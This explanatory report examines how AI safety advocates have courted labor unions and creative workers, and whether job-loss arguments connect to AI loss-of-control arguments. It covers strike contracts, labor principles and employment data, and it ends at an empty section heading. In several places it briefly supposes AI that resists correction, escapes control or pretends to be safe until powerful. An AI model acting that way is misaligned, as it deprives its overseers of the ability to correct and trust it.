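# AI safety advocates' outreach to labor unions and creative workers

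## What did safety advocates, unions and creative workers each want from AI policy?

AI safety advocates mainly worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control, with human extinction as the worst case. Labor unions and creative workers, such as actors, writers, musicians and illustrators, became involved because they worried about jobs, pay, and companies copying their work or faces without permission. Since 2023, some members of these groups have sought each other out, mostly in the United States. Advocates have sought support from unions and artists because of their numbers and public standing, and some unions and artists have endorsed bills and declarations that advocates sponsored.

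Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023, and AI was one of the disputed issues. That same month, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht because he feared that AI threatened human existence, according to the group's *About Us* page.

### The safety organizations

Five organizations recur in what follows, and they differ a good deal in what they ask for.

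The Future of Life Institute, which has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014, has the widest range of activity. It grades nine AI companies on safety, runs a national advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" and argues for a global agreement on AI. It also organized the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Its most far-reaching demand is a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual work. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that development can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute counts about 134,000 signatures.

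The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote the 2023 statement that calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The center also studies employment through its Remote Labor Index, which measures how much remote work AI can automate. But its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists four national security priorities, none of them about jobs: American chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, preventing malicious use of AI, and American leadership in global cooperation on safety.

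Encode works on individual bills. It sponsored California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) to be open about their safety measures and protects employees who report risks. It also helped pass an Illinois law that requires outside audits of those developers, and it runs a coalition against federal preemption, meaning a national law or policy that stops states from making their own rules. Its team page lists ten people. It accepts money from foundations, including the Future of Life Institute, but not from corporations or executives at top AI companies. *Our values and priorities* lists Encode's priorities as catastrophe, children's safety online and extreme concentrations of power, and describes a deliberate search for "strange bedfellows" across party lines. Of the five, Encode probably has the method best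 suited to an alliance with unions.

PauseAI (2024) asks for much more, proposing a treaty among all UN member states and an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve large training runs. Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters, used more than 10^25 operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The proposal also includes a ban on training AI with copyrighted material, which many artists would welcome. PauseAI wants the ban to help with copyright and inequality, but also to slow progress toward superintelligence.

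PauseAI US is separate from its parent group, PauseAI, which no longer endorses it (*PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*). On a donation page, PauseAI US told supporters that it worked with representatives of the actors' union to add existential risk to the union's initiatives, which mostly concerned digital identity and provenance. This is the group's own account, but it is unusually candid about the outreach.

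ControlAI has the narrowest program. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say its single aim is an international prohibition on superintelligence. They speak to lawmakers and the public only about extinction. They deliberately avoid campaigning on other harms because they think a vague dislike of AI produces half-measures, so their program offers little to a union seeking help with layoffs. They put their chance of success at roughly 10% with $50 million a year.

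### What a union can do that an advocacy group cannot

Advocacy groups rely on persuasion and access to lawmakers. PauseAI US says it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. These groups' finances can be fragile. In 2026, the appeal *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* warned that PauseAI's funds would last only until October.

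A union can lobby in the same way, but it does so for members who pay dues and vote, and it can canvass them before an election. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, comprises 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers. One of them, SAG-AFTRA, represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters, stunt performers, voiceover artists and other media professionals. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is much smaller; about 11,500 film and television writers took part in its 2023 strike. The AFL-CIO, the teachers' union AFT and the public employees' union AFSCME all signed a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, urging Congress not to lock the country into a fixed and inadequate federal framework for AI.

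The larger difference is that unions have collective bargaining. They can negotiate pay and conditions with employers, backed by the power to strike, and win an enforceable contract without legislation. Before the writers' strike, the guild proposed that studios not use AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. Nearly five months later, the same companies signed binding rules on AI.

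Union members can use this leverage only against their own employers. Actors can shut down a film set, but they cannot strike against a lab that trains frontier models, because they do not work there. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) notes that legal services, finance and office administration are among the sectors most exposed to AI and among the least unionized. Researchers at the Brookings Institution call this the "Great Mismatch". For safety advocates, this means the unions best able to fight over AI mostly do not represent the workers with the most to lose from it.

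### What the 2023 strikes won

The writers went on strike on May 2, 2023 and reached a tentative agreement on September 24, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The settlement let studios use generative AI but protected writers' credit and fees. Generative AI systems learn from large collections of existing works and produce text, images, sound or video. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI is not a writer under the contract, so nothing it produces counts as literary material. Without that rule, a studio could generate a rough script, hire someone to repair it and pay only the lower rewriting fee. Under the contract, the person who receives such a script counts as its first writer. Studios must disclose AI-generated material when they give it to a writer, and they cannot require a writer to use AI. Writers may use it if the company agrees.

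The guild and the studios did not settle whether companies may train AI on scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law. The 2026 contract added a requirement that studios notify the guild in writing when they license scripts or finished productions to train a commercial AI system, and that the notice include any payment to writers. The guild has pursued the wider question through court briefs and support for disclosure bills.

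According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios wanted to scan background performers, pay them for half a day and reuse the scans for any purpose, including AI training. The strike by SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, lasted 118 days and ended on November 9, 2023, as Buckley (2023) reported in *Hollywood actors tentatively agree to new contract with studios*. Members ratified the contract on December 5 with 78% in favor. The contract went further on AI pay than that year's contracts for writers and directors, which Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) found did not address compensation for digital replicas.

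A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* sets out how the 2023 rules work:

- Consent must be clear and conspicuous, with a separate signature or initials, and the producer must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. A producer cannot collect blanket consent for future projects, apart from a narrow exception for identified series such as a trilogy.
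- When a producer uses the replica in the film for which it made the scan, it must estimate in good faith how many days the actor would have worked in person. It then pays for those days at the actor's own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. Scenes that would have taken four days earn four days' pay, unless the actor's existing fee would have covered the extra work anyway.
- For use in a different film the producer must obtain fresh consent and negotiate a price, with the daily minimum as the floor.
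- If the producer builds a replica without the actor's participation, it must still bargain for consent, but the contract sets no minimum payment and exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire.
- Producers cannot use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the number of people the contract requires.

In *A.I. Consent* (2024), SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer may decline to hire an actor who refuses to be scanned. The right to consent therefore gives actors only advance notice and the chance to turn the job down.

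The contract also offered little protection against "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that resemble no recognizable actor. Producers only had to notify the union and bargain. Union leaders defended the deal as a foundation, and one told the Los Angeles Times in *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) that "if there's no language on the page, there's nowhere to start to build." Later bargaining partly supports this. In 2026 the studios accepted that a synthetic performer must bring "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. If talks over a particular use fail, the union can seek damages from an arbitrator. However, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes that the parties did not define the phrase, so its force will depend on the first disputes.

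In 2025, after their own strike of nearly a year, video game performers won the further right to suspend consent to the use of their replicas during a strike. Without that right, a company could continue production using replicas of the striking performers.

### What organized labor asks for

The AFL-CIO launched its "Workers First Initiative on AI" on October 15, 2025. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains eight principles:

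1. Labor rights and bargaining. Employers should negotiate the adoption of AI with workers. Where it displaces people, they should get advance notice, income support and retraining. Employers must not use AI to detect or punish organizing.
2. Limits on harmful workplace uses. Workers should know what data employers collect and have to opt in. A human should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal those on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Employers should test systems before and during use, and whistleblowers need protection.
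3. Copyright and likeness. AI companies should not train on creative works without explicit consent and payment.
4. Training. Joint labor-management programs and registered apprenticeships should replace cheap courses that promise quick fixes.
5. A voice in research. Unions should take part in AI research that taxpayers fund.
6. Transparency and accountability. Workers should get understandable explanations and be free to override an AI decision without retaliation, above all in safety-sensitive work. Companies whose systems cause harm should face liability and significant financial penalties.
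7. Government purchasing. Public agencies should not buy unsafe systems, and should negotiate with their workforce before they adopt new tools.
8. Civil rights and democracy. The law should bar discriminatory systems, and those who use AI to undermine elections should face serious consequences.

Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) presented the launch as a warning about the mass job losses that AI leaders predict. The principles are more measured. They treat displacement as a possibility ("If AI does lead to job disruption") and give more space to surveillance, automated discipline and bargaining rights. They don't mention superintelligence or loss of human control, or limit how powerful a model may become. At the launch, the president of California's labor federation, Lorena Gonzalez, did call unregulated AI an "existential threat to workers, the public and humanity",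 and the AFL-CIO said it would fight for "strong AI safety policy" in the states. But "safety" there includes safety in warehouses and hospital wards, while Encode or ControlAI would use the word to mean preventing biological weapons or a system that escapes control.

Whistleblower protection, testing, transparency and liability each appear in labor's principles and in at least one safety group's program, so the two sides could support the same bill even where they fear different things.

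Their timelines are harder to reconcile. A union expects to renegotiate its contract every few years and improve on the last one. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, the actors' 2026 contract runs for four years, which takes it to 2030. ControlAI believes superintelligence could arrive before then.

Creative workers and unions overlap in the comparison below because some creative workers, such as film actors and screenwriters, have unions and can strike. Many novelists and illustrators have no employer to strike against and depend on copyright law, contracts and public sympathy.

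| | Safety advocates | Unions | Creative workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Mass death, extinction, permanent loss of human control | Job loss, surveillance, unsafe or unfair management by software | Unpaid use of work, voice and likeness; replacement by AI output |
| When | Within years, possibly before 2030 | Already under way, with larger job losses possible | Already under way |
| Who is responsible | Developers of frontier models, and governments that fail to restrain them | Employers and public agencies that deploy AI, and technology companies that resist rules | Studios and other clients, and developers that train on their work |
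| Remedy | From transparency laws and audits to a treaty or outright ban | Bargaining, notice, human review, liability | Consent, credit and payment, through contracts and copyright law |

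## How does losing jobs connect to losing control of AI?

Unionists and safety advocates both call AI an existential threat, but they usually mean different things. PauseAI is talking about human extinction. Aaron Novik, an organizer with the Amazon Labor Union, was talking about strikes. He told AFP, in *US labor unions fight to contain AI disruption* (2025), that withholding labor is one of the only tools workers have, and he called the prospect of AI taking it away "a real existential issue."

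In Novik's scenario, workers lose their livelihoods and the power to defend them, but nobody dies. Some writers use "existential" for both the loss of livelihoods and the threat to humanity. *Is AI's brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?*, an article about PauseAI in the left-wing labor newspaper People's World, opens with "existential threats that the technology poses to workers and humanity at large". Wording like that can win agreement from people who believe in only one of the two threats.

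Safety advocates make four arguments connecting job loss to loss of control over AI. They often conflate them, but the arguments rest on different premises, and some are much stronger than others.

### Common cause

This argument holds that a system able to do every job is also a system that could escape control:

1. The leading labs are trying to build AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.
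2. AI that could do all of this work could also do AI research, break into computers and plan far ahead, so it could build more powerful successors and resist correction.
3. Nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under human control.
4. So the project that threatens people's jobs also threatens their control over the future.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter that called for a six-month pause. Its signatories, 27,565 by early May 2023, asked whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" and whether to risk losing control of civilization, but they did not argue that one leads to the other. For economic disruption, they proposed only "well-resourced institutions" to help society cope. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the former presidential candidate Andrew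 Yang, but no union official. In *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Goldfarb (2024) considered the letter's questions one at a time, as an economist. He left open whether AI would greatly raise productivity and whether it would increase or reduce inequality.

In *AI is not just coming for your job*, PauseAI connects job loss to loss of control. It calls job loss "only the tip of the iceberg" and says the labs want systems more capable than humans in every domain, including building more powerful AI. Some advocates now call this the "race to replace". For evidence, PauseAI quotes OpenAI's mission to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". PauseAI reads this as a plan to automate every job on the planet, which is a stretch, because the mission covers only "most" such work and employers might not replace everyone whom a machine can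 outperform. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that OpenAI is aiming for general ability rather than a set of separate tools, and the quotation supports that.

The argument linking job loss to loss of control works for total automation but poorly for the job losses unions usually fight. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research that found online job posts for writing and coding fell 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators did. Those early systems took work from freelancers and had no realistic prospect of escaping anyone's control. The same is true of a driverless truck or a digital replica of an actor.

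An AI catastrophe could also come while most people still have jobs, because a system that helps someone build a biological weapon does not need to be able to nurse a patient or wire a house. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator has a real grievance, and the common-cause argument gives her a reason to ask what the same companies are building next, but no particular reason to fear extinction.

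### An early sign

Another argument treats layoffs as evidence:

1. People find it easy to dismiss warnings about systems that do not exist yet.
2. Layoffs are visible, and they happen when AI becomes good enough to do paid work.
3. AI that is good enough for paid work is on the way to AI that could cause a catastrophe.
4. So layoffs give the public a reason to take the warnings seriously.

Some safety groups already watch the labor market in this way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* contained both an announcement of the group's Remote Labor Index and a call for a moratorium on superintelligence. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse with Luke Drago* list "economic warning signs to monitor" among the topics. PauseAI's chapters are collecting workers' accounts of how AI has changed their lives. At least one proposal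 would go further and use unrest over automation to win a ban.

Treating layoffs as a warning sign of losing control of AI has two problems. First, layoffs are evidence of what AI can do, but little evidence of whether people control it. An AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would cause as many layoffs as one that was scheming, and possibly more, because employers would trust it. Second, employment probably lags behind ability, since firms take time to reorganize. If people learn to rely on layoffs as the warning, they will take a calm labor market to mean there is no danger, whatever AI systems can do by then.

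The argument may work politically even if it is weak evidence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, points out that when movements form, whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than its real cause. But the real cause matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how close a dangerous system is.

### Job-loss forecasts and what has happened so far

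The most quoted forecast came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. AFP reported this as half of "low-skilled" white-collar jobs, which is a different group, since a junior lawyer is entry-level but not low-skilled.

A larger estimate came in October 2025, when Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report for Senator Bernie Sanders, warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, about three in five, in ten years. The staff got the figure by asking ChatGPT to read the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could perform. The jobs that could be replaced include those of 89% of fast food and counter workers, 64%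 of accountants, 47% of truck drivers and 40% of registered nurses.

A chatbot's guess about which tasks a machine could do doesn't reliably predict how many people employers will dismiss, because that also depends on cost, regulation, customers' preferences and new kinds of work. The staff acknowledged that the analysis "reflects all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and shows one potential future. They also quoted Amodei and Elon Musk in support. The report is therefore not an independent check on what AI companies predict, since much of it consists of those companies' predictions and the output of one of their products.

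So far, unemployment has fallen instead, from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026 (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so he may still be right, but the earliest date in it has passed.

Hiring looks worse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that revisions had removed another 78,000 jobs from the September and October counts. A bank economist Carbonaro quotes explained the combination without mentioning AI, saying that with an aging workforce and less immigration, the country needs fewer new jobs to stay at full employment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect may be showing up as slower hiring rather than unemployment.

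The best evidence that AI affects hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll data through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to other workers, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers remained steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than assisting the person doing them, and the result held when the researchers excluded technology firms. Pay barely changed, so employers seem to have responded by employing fewer young people rather than paying them less.

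Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same thing in government survey data from summer 2026 and did not find it. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job did not change the result.

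Both studies can be right, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured employment in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu measured unemployment among all recent graduates. A graduate who cannot get hired as a programmer and takes a job in a hospital office counts as a loss in the first study but not in the second.

The other measures disagree too:

- EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab had found no clear employment signal.
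- Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023, but only about 1,200 in October 2026, as Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reported. In August the bank had described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries. By late October it saw them spreading from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.
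- In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, which SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement because of it.

The last two figures are hard to reconcile. If 6.9 million unemployed people make up 4.0% of the labor force, then about 166 million Americans have jobs. Three percent of them is five million, more than twenty times Goldman's count. Neither number deserves much weight, because workers can only guess why they lost a job and companies announce only some of their cuts. The survey also misses the effect in the payroll data, because people who were never hired have no lost job to report.

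The evidence shows a probable effect on young workers in exposed occupations, but one far smaller than forecast. This is a weak early sign of catastrophe. It is also awkward for unions, which represent people who already have jobs, because the people who seem to be losing out are mostly those who were never hired.

Sceptics go further and say that the forecasts are marketing. In *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, Scherer (2026) sees no sign that generative AI is displacing knowledge workers on a large scale, or that it could. He points out that Anthropic has nearly $1 trillion in future spending commitments and that, when it registered to sell shares, it told investors the world's knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025.

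In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* makes a similar case about economic scenarios that Anthropic published two months before its shares began trading. In the most extreme, the American economy grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, and labor's share of national income drops from 60% to 45%. Conor Lynch, who wrote the article, thinks that such forecasts have fueled the investment boom and that the industry now needs something close to them to come true.

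The financial motive is real, but we can't tell from it whether the forecasts are true. A company would make the same forecast whether it expected to replace millions of workers or only wanted investors to believe it would. The marketing explanation also doesn't fit all the facts. In the passage Scherer quotes from the filing, Anthropic talks about making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive", while Amodei predicted mass unemployment in public, where the prediction invites regulation and hostility from unions. Scherer's claim about what AI *can* do also goes beyond the employment data, which only cover what employers have done with AI so far.

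If Scherer is right about AI's abilities, though, there is less reason to fear either job loss or loss of control, because the common-cause argument ties the two together. AI that cannot do an accountant's job is probably not about to escape human control.

### Lost leverage

In this argument people lose control of their future even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
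2. AI that replaces human labor would end much of that dependence.
3. Votes, strikes and protests lose much of their force when the people behind them are no longer needed.
4. So people could permanently lose the means to make the powerful listen.

The main source is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It observes that economies and states serve human needs reasonably well, but that this isn't guaranteed. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and judgment to run. As AI takes over the work, the influence people have from being needed disappears, and their deliberate influence weakens.

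The losses then reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape regulation in ways that make them wealthier. Kulveit and colleagues say that unions lose leverage once employers can replace striking workers with AI, and that protest becomes a weaker check on the state. They call the end point an existential catastrophe because humanity would have permanently lost its influence, whether or not anyone intended harm.

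This meaning of "existential" is much closer to Novik's than to PauseAI's usual one. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, made the connection when he told People's World that "labor doesn't just give you money, it gives you power."

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in their essay series The Intelligence Curse. They argue that citizens have bargaining power because their leaders need them for an economy and an army. They compare a government that lived off AI to rentier states, which live off a resource such as oil rather than taxes and tend to do worse than other countries at raising ordinary people's living standards. An AI-funded government would face the same temptation to neglect its citizens, with higher stakes.

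An invented example shows how this would work in a strike. A firm has 1,000 workers, takes in $1,000,000 a day and pays each worker $300 a day. If everyone strikes, the firm loses the revenue but saves $300,000 in wages, so each day costs it $700,000. Now suppose AI can do some of the strikers' work, revenue falls only in proportion to the work left undone, and having AI do all of it would cost $50,000 a day.

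| Share of work AI can cover | Revenue lost per day | Wages saved | Cost of AI | Net cost of the strike to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| 25% | $750,000 | $300,000 | $12,500 | $462,500 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| 75% | $250,000 | $300,000 | $37,500 | −$12,500 (a gain) |

Each striker gives up $300 a day in every row, while the firm's losses shrink as AI becomes able to do more of the work, reaching zero at about 74%. The losses disappear before AI can do everything because the firm saves all of the strikers' wages but loses only part of its revenue.

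Employers have already tried, crudely, to replace strikers with AI. Vogt and Subasinghe, two labor lawyers writing on the blog OnLabor, describe a strike at The Guardian in late 2024 during which managers used AI to write headlines. Striking journalists found the headlines "weird", so AI was probably a poor substitute. Weeks earlier, the head of the AI company Perplexity had offered his services to the publisher of The New York Times while its technology staff were on strike. He later said he had meant technical support on a high-traffic day, not replacements, but technical support was the strikers' job.

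American law gives strikers limited protection against replacement. Employers may permanently replace people who strike over pay and conditions with other people, but Gantt, in *Automation as Retaliation*, finds the law ambiguous on whether they may permanently automate those jobs. He proposes requiring the employer to prove a legitimate business reason for doing so. Vogt and Subasinghe argue that international labor standards already forbid automating strikers' jobs, though the International Labour Organization's supervisory bodies have yet to hear a case. The video game performers' right to suspend consent to their digital replicas during a strike addresses the same problem by contract.

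The weakest point in the argument is the assumption that workers' leverage declines smoothly. The example assumes that AI's share of the work brings in the same share of the revenue, but real work often has steps that hold up everything else. Suppose AI does 90% of the firm's work, and the firm keeps 100 people for the rest, without whom it can sell nothing. A strike by those 100 people would wipe out the $925,000 that the firm now has left on a normal day after wages and AI costs. That is $9,250 per striker, compared with $700 in the original firm.

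Partial automation can give the remaining workers more leverage, at least until AI can do their part too. The workers it replaces lose both their jobs and their leverage. Dockworkers are a somewhat similar case. AFP reported that the International Longshoremen's Association had won a moratorium on full automation of certain port operations. But an official of the retail workers' union told AFP that the labor movement as a whole lacks the bargaining power of such strategic or highly visible sectors.

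Another objection is that people who lose their jobs would still have political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that "humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI" and could redistribute the gains to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes carry less weight once a government no longer depends on its citizens economically. The central disagreement is over how much of democracy's strength comes from its rules and how much from the usefulness of its citizens. The comparison with oil states supports Kulveit and colleagues, but it is only suggestive, because many of those states never had strong democratic institutions to lose.

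Jedlička objects that these scenarios show a society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, and cites the Hollywood writers' strike as an early case. He adds that highly skilled workers now face displacement and may be better placed to organize than earlier victims of automation. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12 and farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct effect was often short-lived. If organized resistance could stop the slide, though, advocates who worry about gradual disempowerment have a strong reason to want powerful unions, even if those unions never endorse a bill on catastrophic risk.

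Wages are an unreliable guide to workers' leverage. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) traces a fall in labor's share of American national income from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower that share even as it raised average wages. If that is right, a union could win good raises for years while its members' leverage declined. Carbonaro reports that in November 2026 wages had grown by 3.0% in a year, with inflation near 4%, so real wages were falling. But with unemployment at 4.0%, employers clearly still need workers, so the loss of leverage remains a prediction.

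### A shared remedy

The fourth argument is practical, and it does not require the two sides to agree on what they fear:

1. Mass job loss and loss of control would both come from AI more capable than today's.
2. Slowing the development of frontier models would delay both.
3. So workers and safety advocates should support the same limits.

PauseAI wants companies to stop work on the riskiest AI systems, and to resume only after outside evaluators have seen proof that those systems are safe. To support this, it plans coalitions with unions, student groups, parents' associations, healthcare workers and creative industries. It is open about its priorities, stating that "this is not a campaign to save any one job."

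A pause would give both sides time they could use. Hazra and colleagues say one of the main risks to workers is that automation is outpacing society's ability to adapt. Unions adapt through contracts, and the actors' current one runs until 2030. If frontier models improved more slowly, unions would get more rounds of bargaining before the models could do most of their members' work.

But a pause on new models would not affect the ones already in use. The signatories of the 2023 letter said they were asking for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, not on AI development in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a fall in young workers' employment that happened with models employers could already buy. During a pause, a studio could still make digital replicas, and a warehouse could still use software to discipline its staff.

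A pause on AI development would serve both safety advocates and workers only until the control problem is solved. PauseAI would end the pause once AI is safe, and a safe system can still take someone's job. A reliable, obedient AI would replace a worker better than an erratic one. Once evaluators were satisfied, safety advocates would have what they wanted, but workers would still face the system they feared.

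Many unions are not asking for a halt. Virginia Doellgast, who studies labor relations at Cornell University, told AFP that workers are usually not trying to stop technological change and "just want to have some control." Unions that do want outright bans tend to target particular machines. The Teamsters, for example, want to ban driverless trucks, which few safety advocates regard as a catastrophic risk.

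People who agree that losing jobs means losing leverage also disagree about what to do. Hazra and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues on the loss of human influence, and argue that the greatest immediate risk may be damage to human agency and economic dignity at work. They recommend support for displaced workers, royalties for training data, better detection of AI-generated content and a wider range of voices in policymaking. The Senate staff proposed a 32-hour week, a robot tax and worker-elected seats on company boards. None of these measures would limit how capable a model may become. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from displaced labor to people who cannot afford to survive, and places much of the risk management downstream, in how society absorbs AI and meets people's needs.

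In *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng treats extinction as speculation but sees a realistic long-term risk that many people will no longer be able to contribute economically. His solution is to make AI available to everyone, which is close to the opposite of a pause. An advocate who fears that a powerful model could help someone kill millions of people would consider this the worst available option, but a worker who accepted only the argument about leverage could reasonably prefer it.

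## Should groups that fear extinction campaign on jobs, and does it persuade?

Safety advocates who see a link between job loss and catastrophe still have to decide whether to campaign on jobs. ControlAI talks to the public only about extinction, while PauseAI wants unions in its coalition. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), two philosophers at the University of Oslo, argue in *Automation and its Discontents* that anger over automation is the most promising way to win a long-lasting ban on research into advanced AI.

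### Using unrest over automation to win a ban

Their argument starts from a problem that Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne raised in the same journal, Philosophy of AI. People are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm. Ordinary safety work prevents small accidents, so it may also prevent the warnings that would lead to a ban. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and then use them to campaign against dangerous research.

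Sterri and Skjelbred agree that people need to see harm first, but doubt that accidents can be relied on for this. It is hard to justify letting people get hurt for a ban that may never come. An accident would also have to be the right size, since companies could pass off a small one as a fixable glitch and a huge one might leave nobody able to respond. And there may be no accidents to learn from, because a dangerous system could pretend to be safe until it was powerful enough not to need to.

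Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses would work better. If AI replaces workers quickly, people will lose jobs faster than they can find or train for new ones. Some won't retrain, because they expect AI to take the next job too. Sudden displacement has caused revolts before, and a company can't easily describe mass unemployment as a glitch. Unions could then coordinate across borders and press governments to sign and enforce a global ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that safety organizations, "consisting of a small elite", could do this alone. Employers' organizations and small businesses might join if AI threatened their finances. The movement would demand a freeze on AI at a level that could not endanger more jobs, which would incidentally protect everyone from extinction.

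The plan works only if the losses come fast. In a slow transition, new jobs appear, governments offer concessions, and people who lose out blame themselves for not learning the right skills. So Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that, in the short run, safety advocates might do well to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. In its principles, the AFL-CIO asks for advance notice, income support and retraining, which are roughly the policies advocates would oppose under this strategy.

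Sterri and Skjelbred raise most of the objections themselves. They concede that the strategy is "ethically dubious", but reply that business ethics generally allows a firm to replace workers with machines if it gives them due notice, partly because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. This reply seems weak. A firm that automates wants cheaper production and accepts layoffs as a side effect, whereas an advocate following this plan would want the layoffs because they hurt. Advocates would also find it harder to appeal to the long-run benefits, since they aim to halt the technology before most of those benefits arrive.

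Mass unemployment could also make catastrophe more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred note that it might leave more skilled people willing to use AI for attacks, bring authoritarian governments to power, and raise international tensions, increasing the risk of nuclear war. But they argue that slowing automation would be difficult before workers felt threatened. A ban on deployment alone would let research continue, so much stronger systems would arrive all at once when the ban collapsed.

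Advocates who had helped to speed up automation would also have little credibility leading workers against it. The paper's solution is for some advocates to provoke the backlash and others to build the coalition. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether this could work without becoming public, and publishing the idea in a journal has made that harder.

The most important question is whether mass layoffs would come before dangerous AI. Sterri and Skjelbred think they would, because investors will stop paying for more capable models unless companies keep selling useful products. But investors can pay for years on expectations alone, and employers adopt new tools slowly. American employment data so far show slow change, which Sterri and Skjelbred expect to weaken resistance.

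Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, finds that many American unions see reasons to back the AI industry despite the predicted job losses. This doesn't refute the Oslo argument, which concerns a sudden shock that has not happened, but it does make "natural allies", the paper's phrase for groups that AI threatens financially, look optimistic. If the industry's growth gives some union members work while its products take work from others, a shock could split the labor movement.

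### Could AI developers strike over safety?

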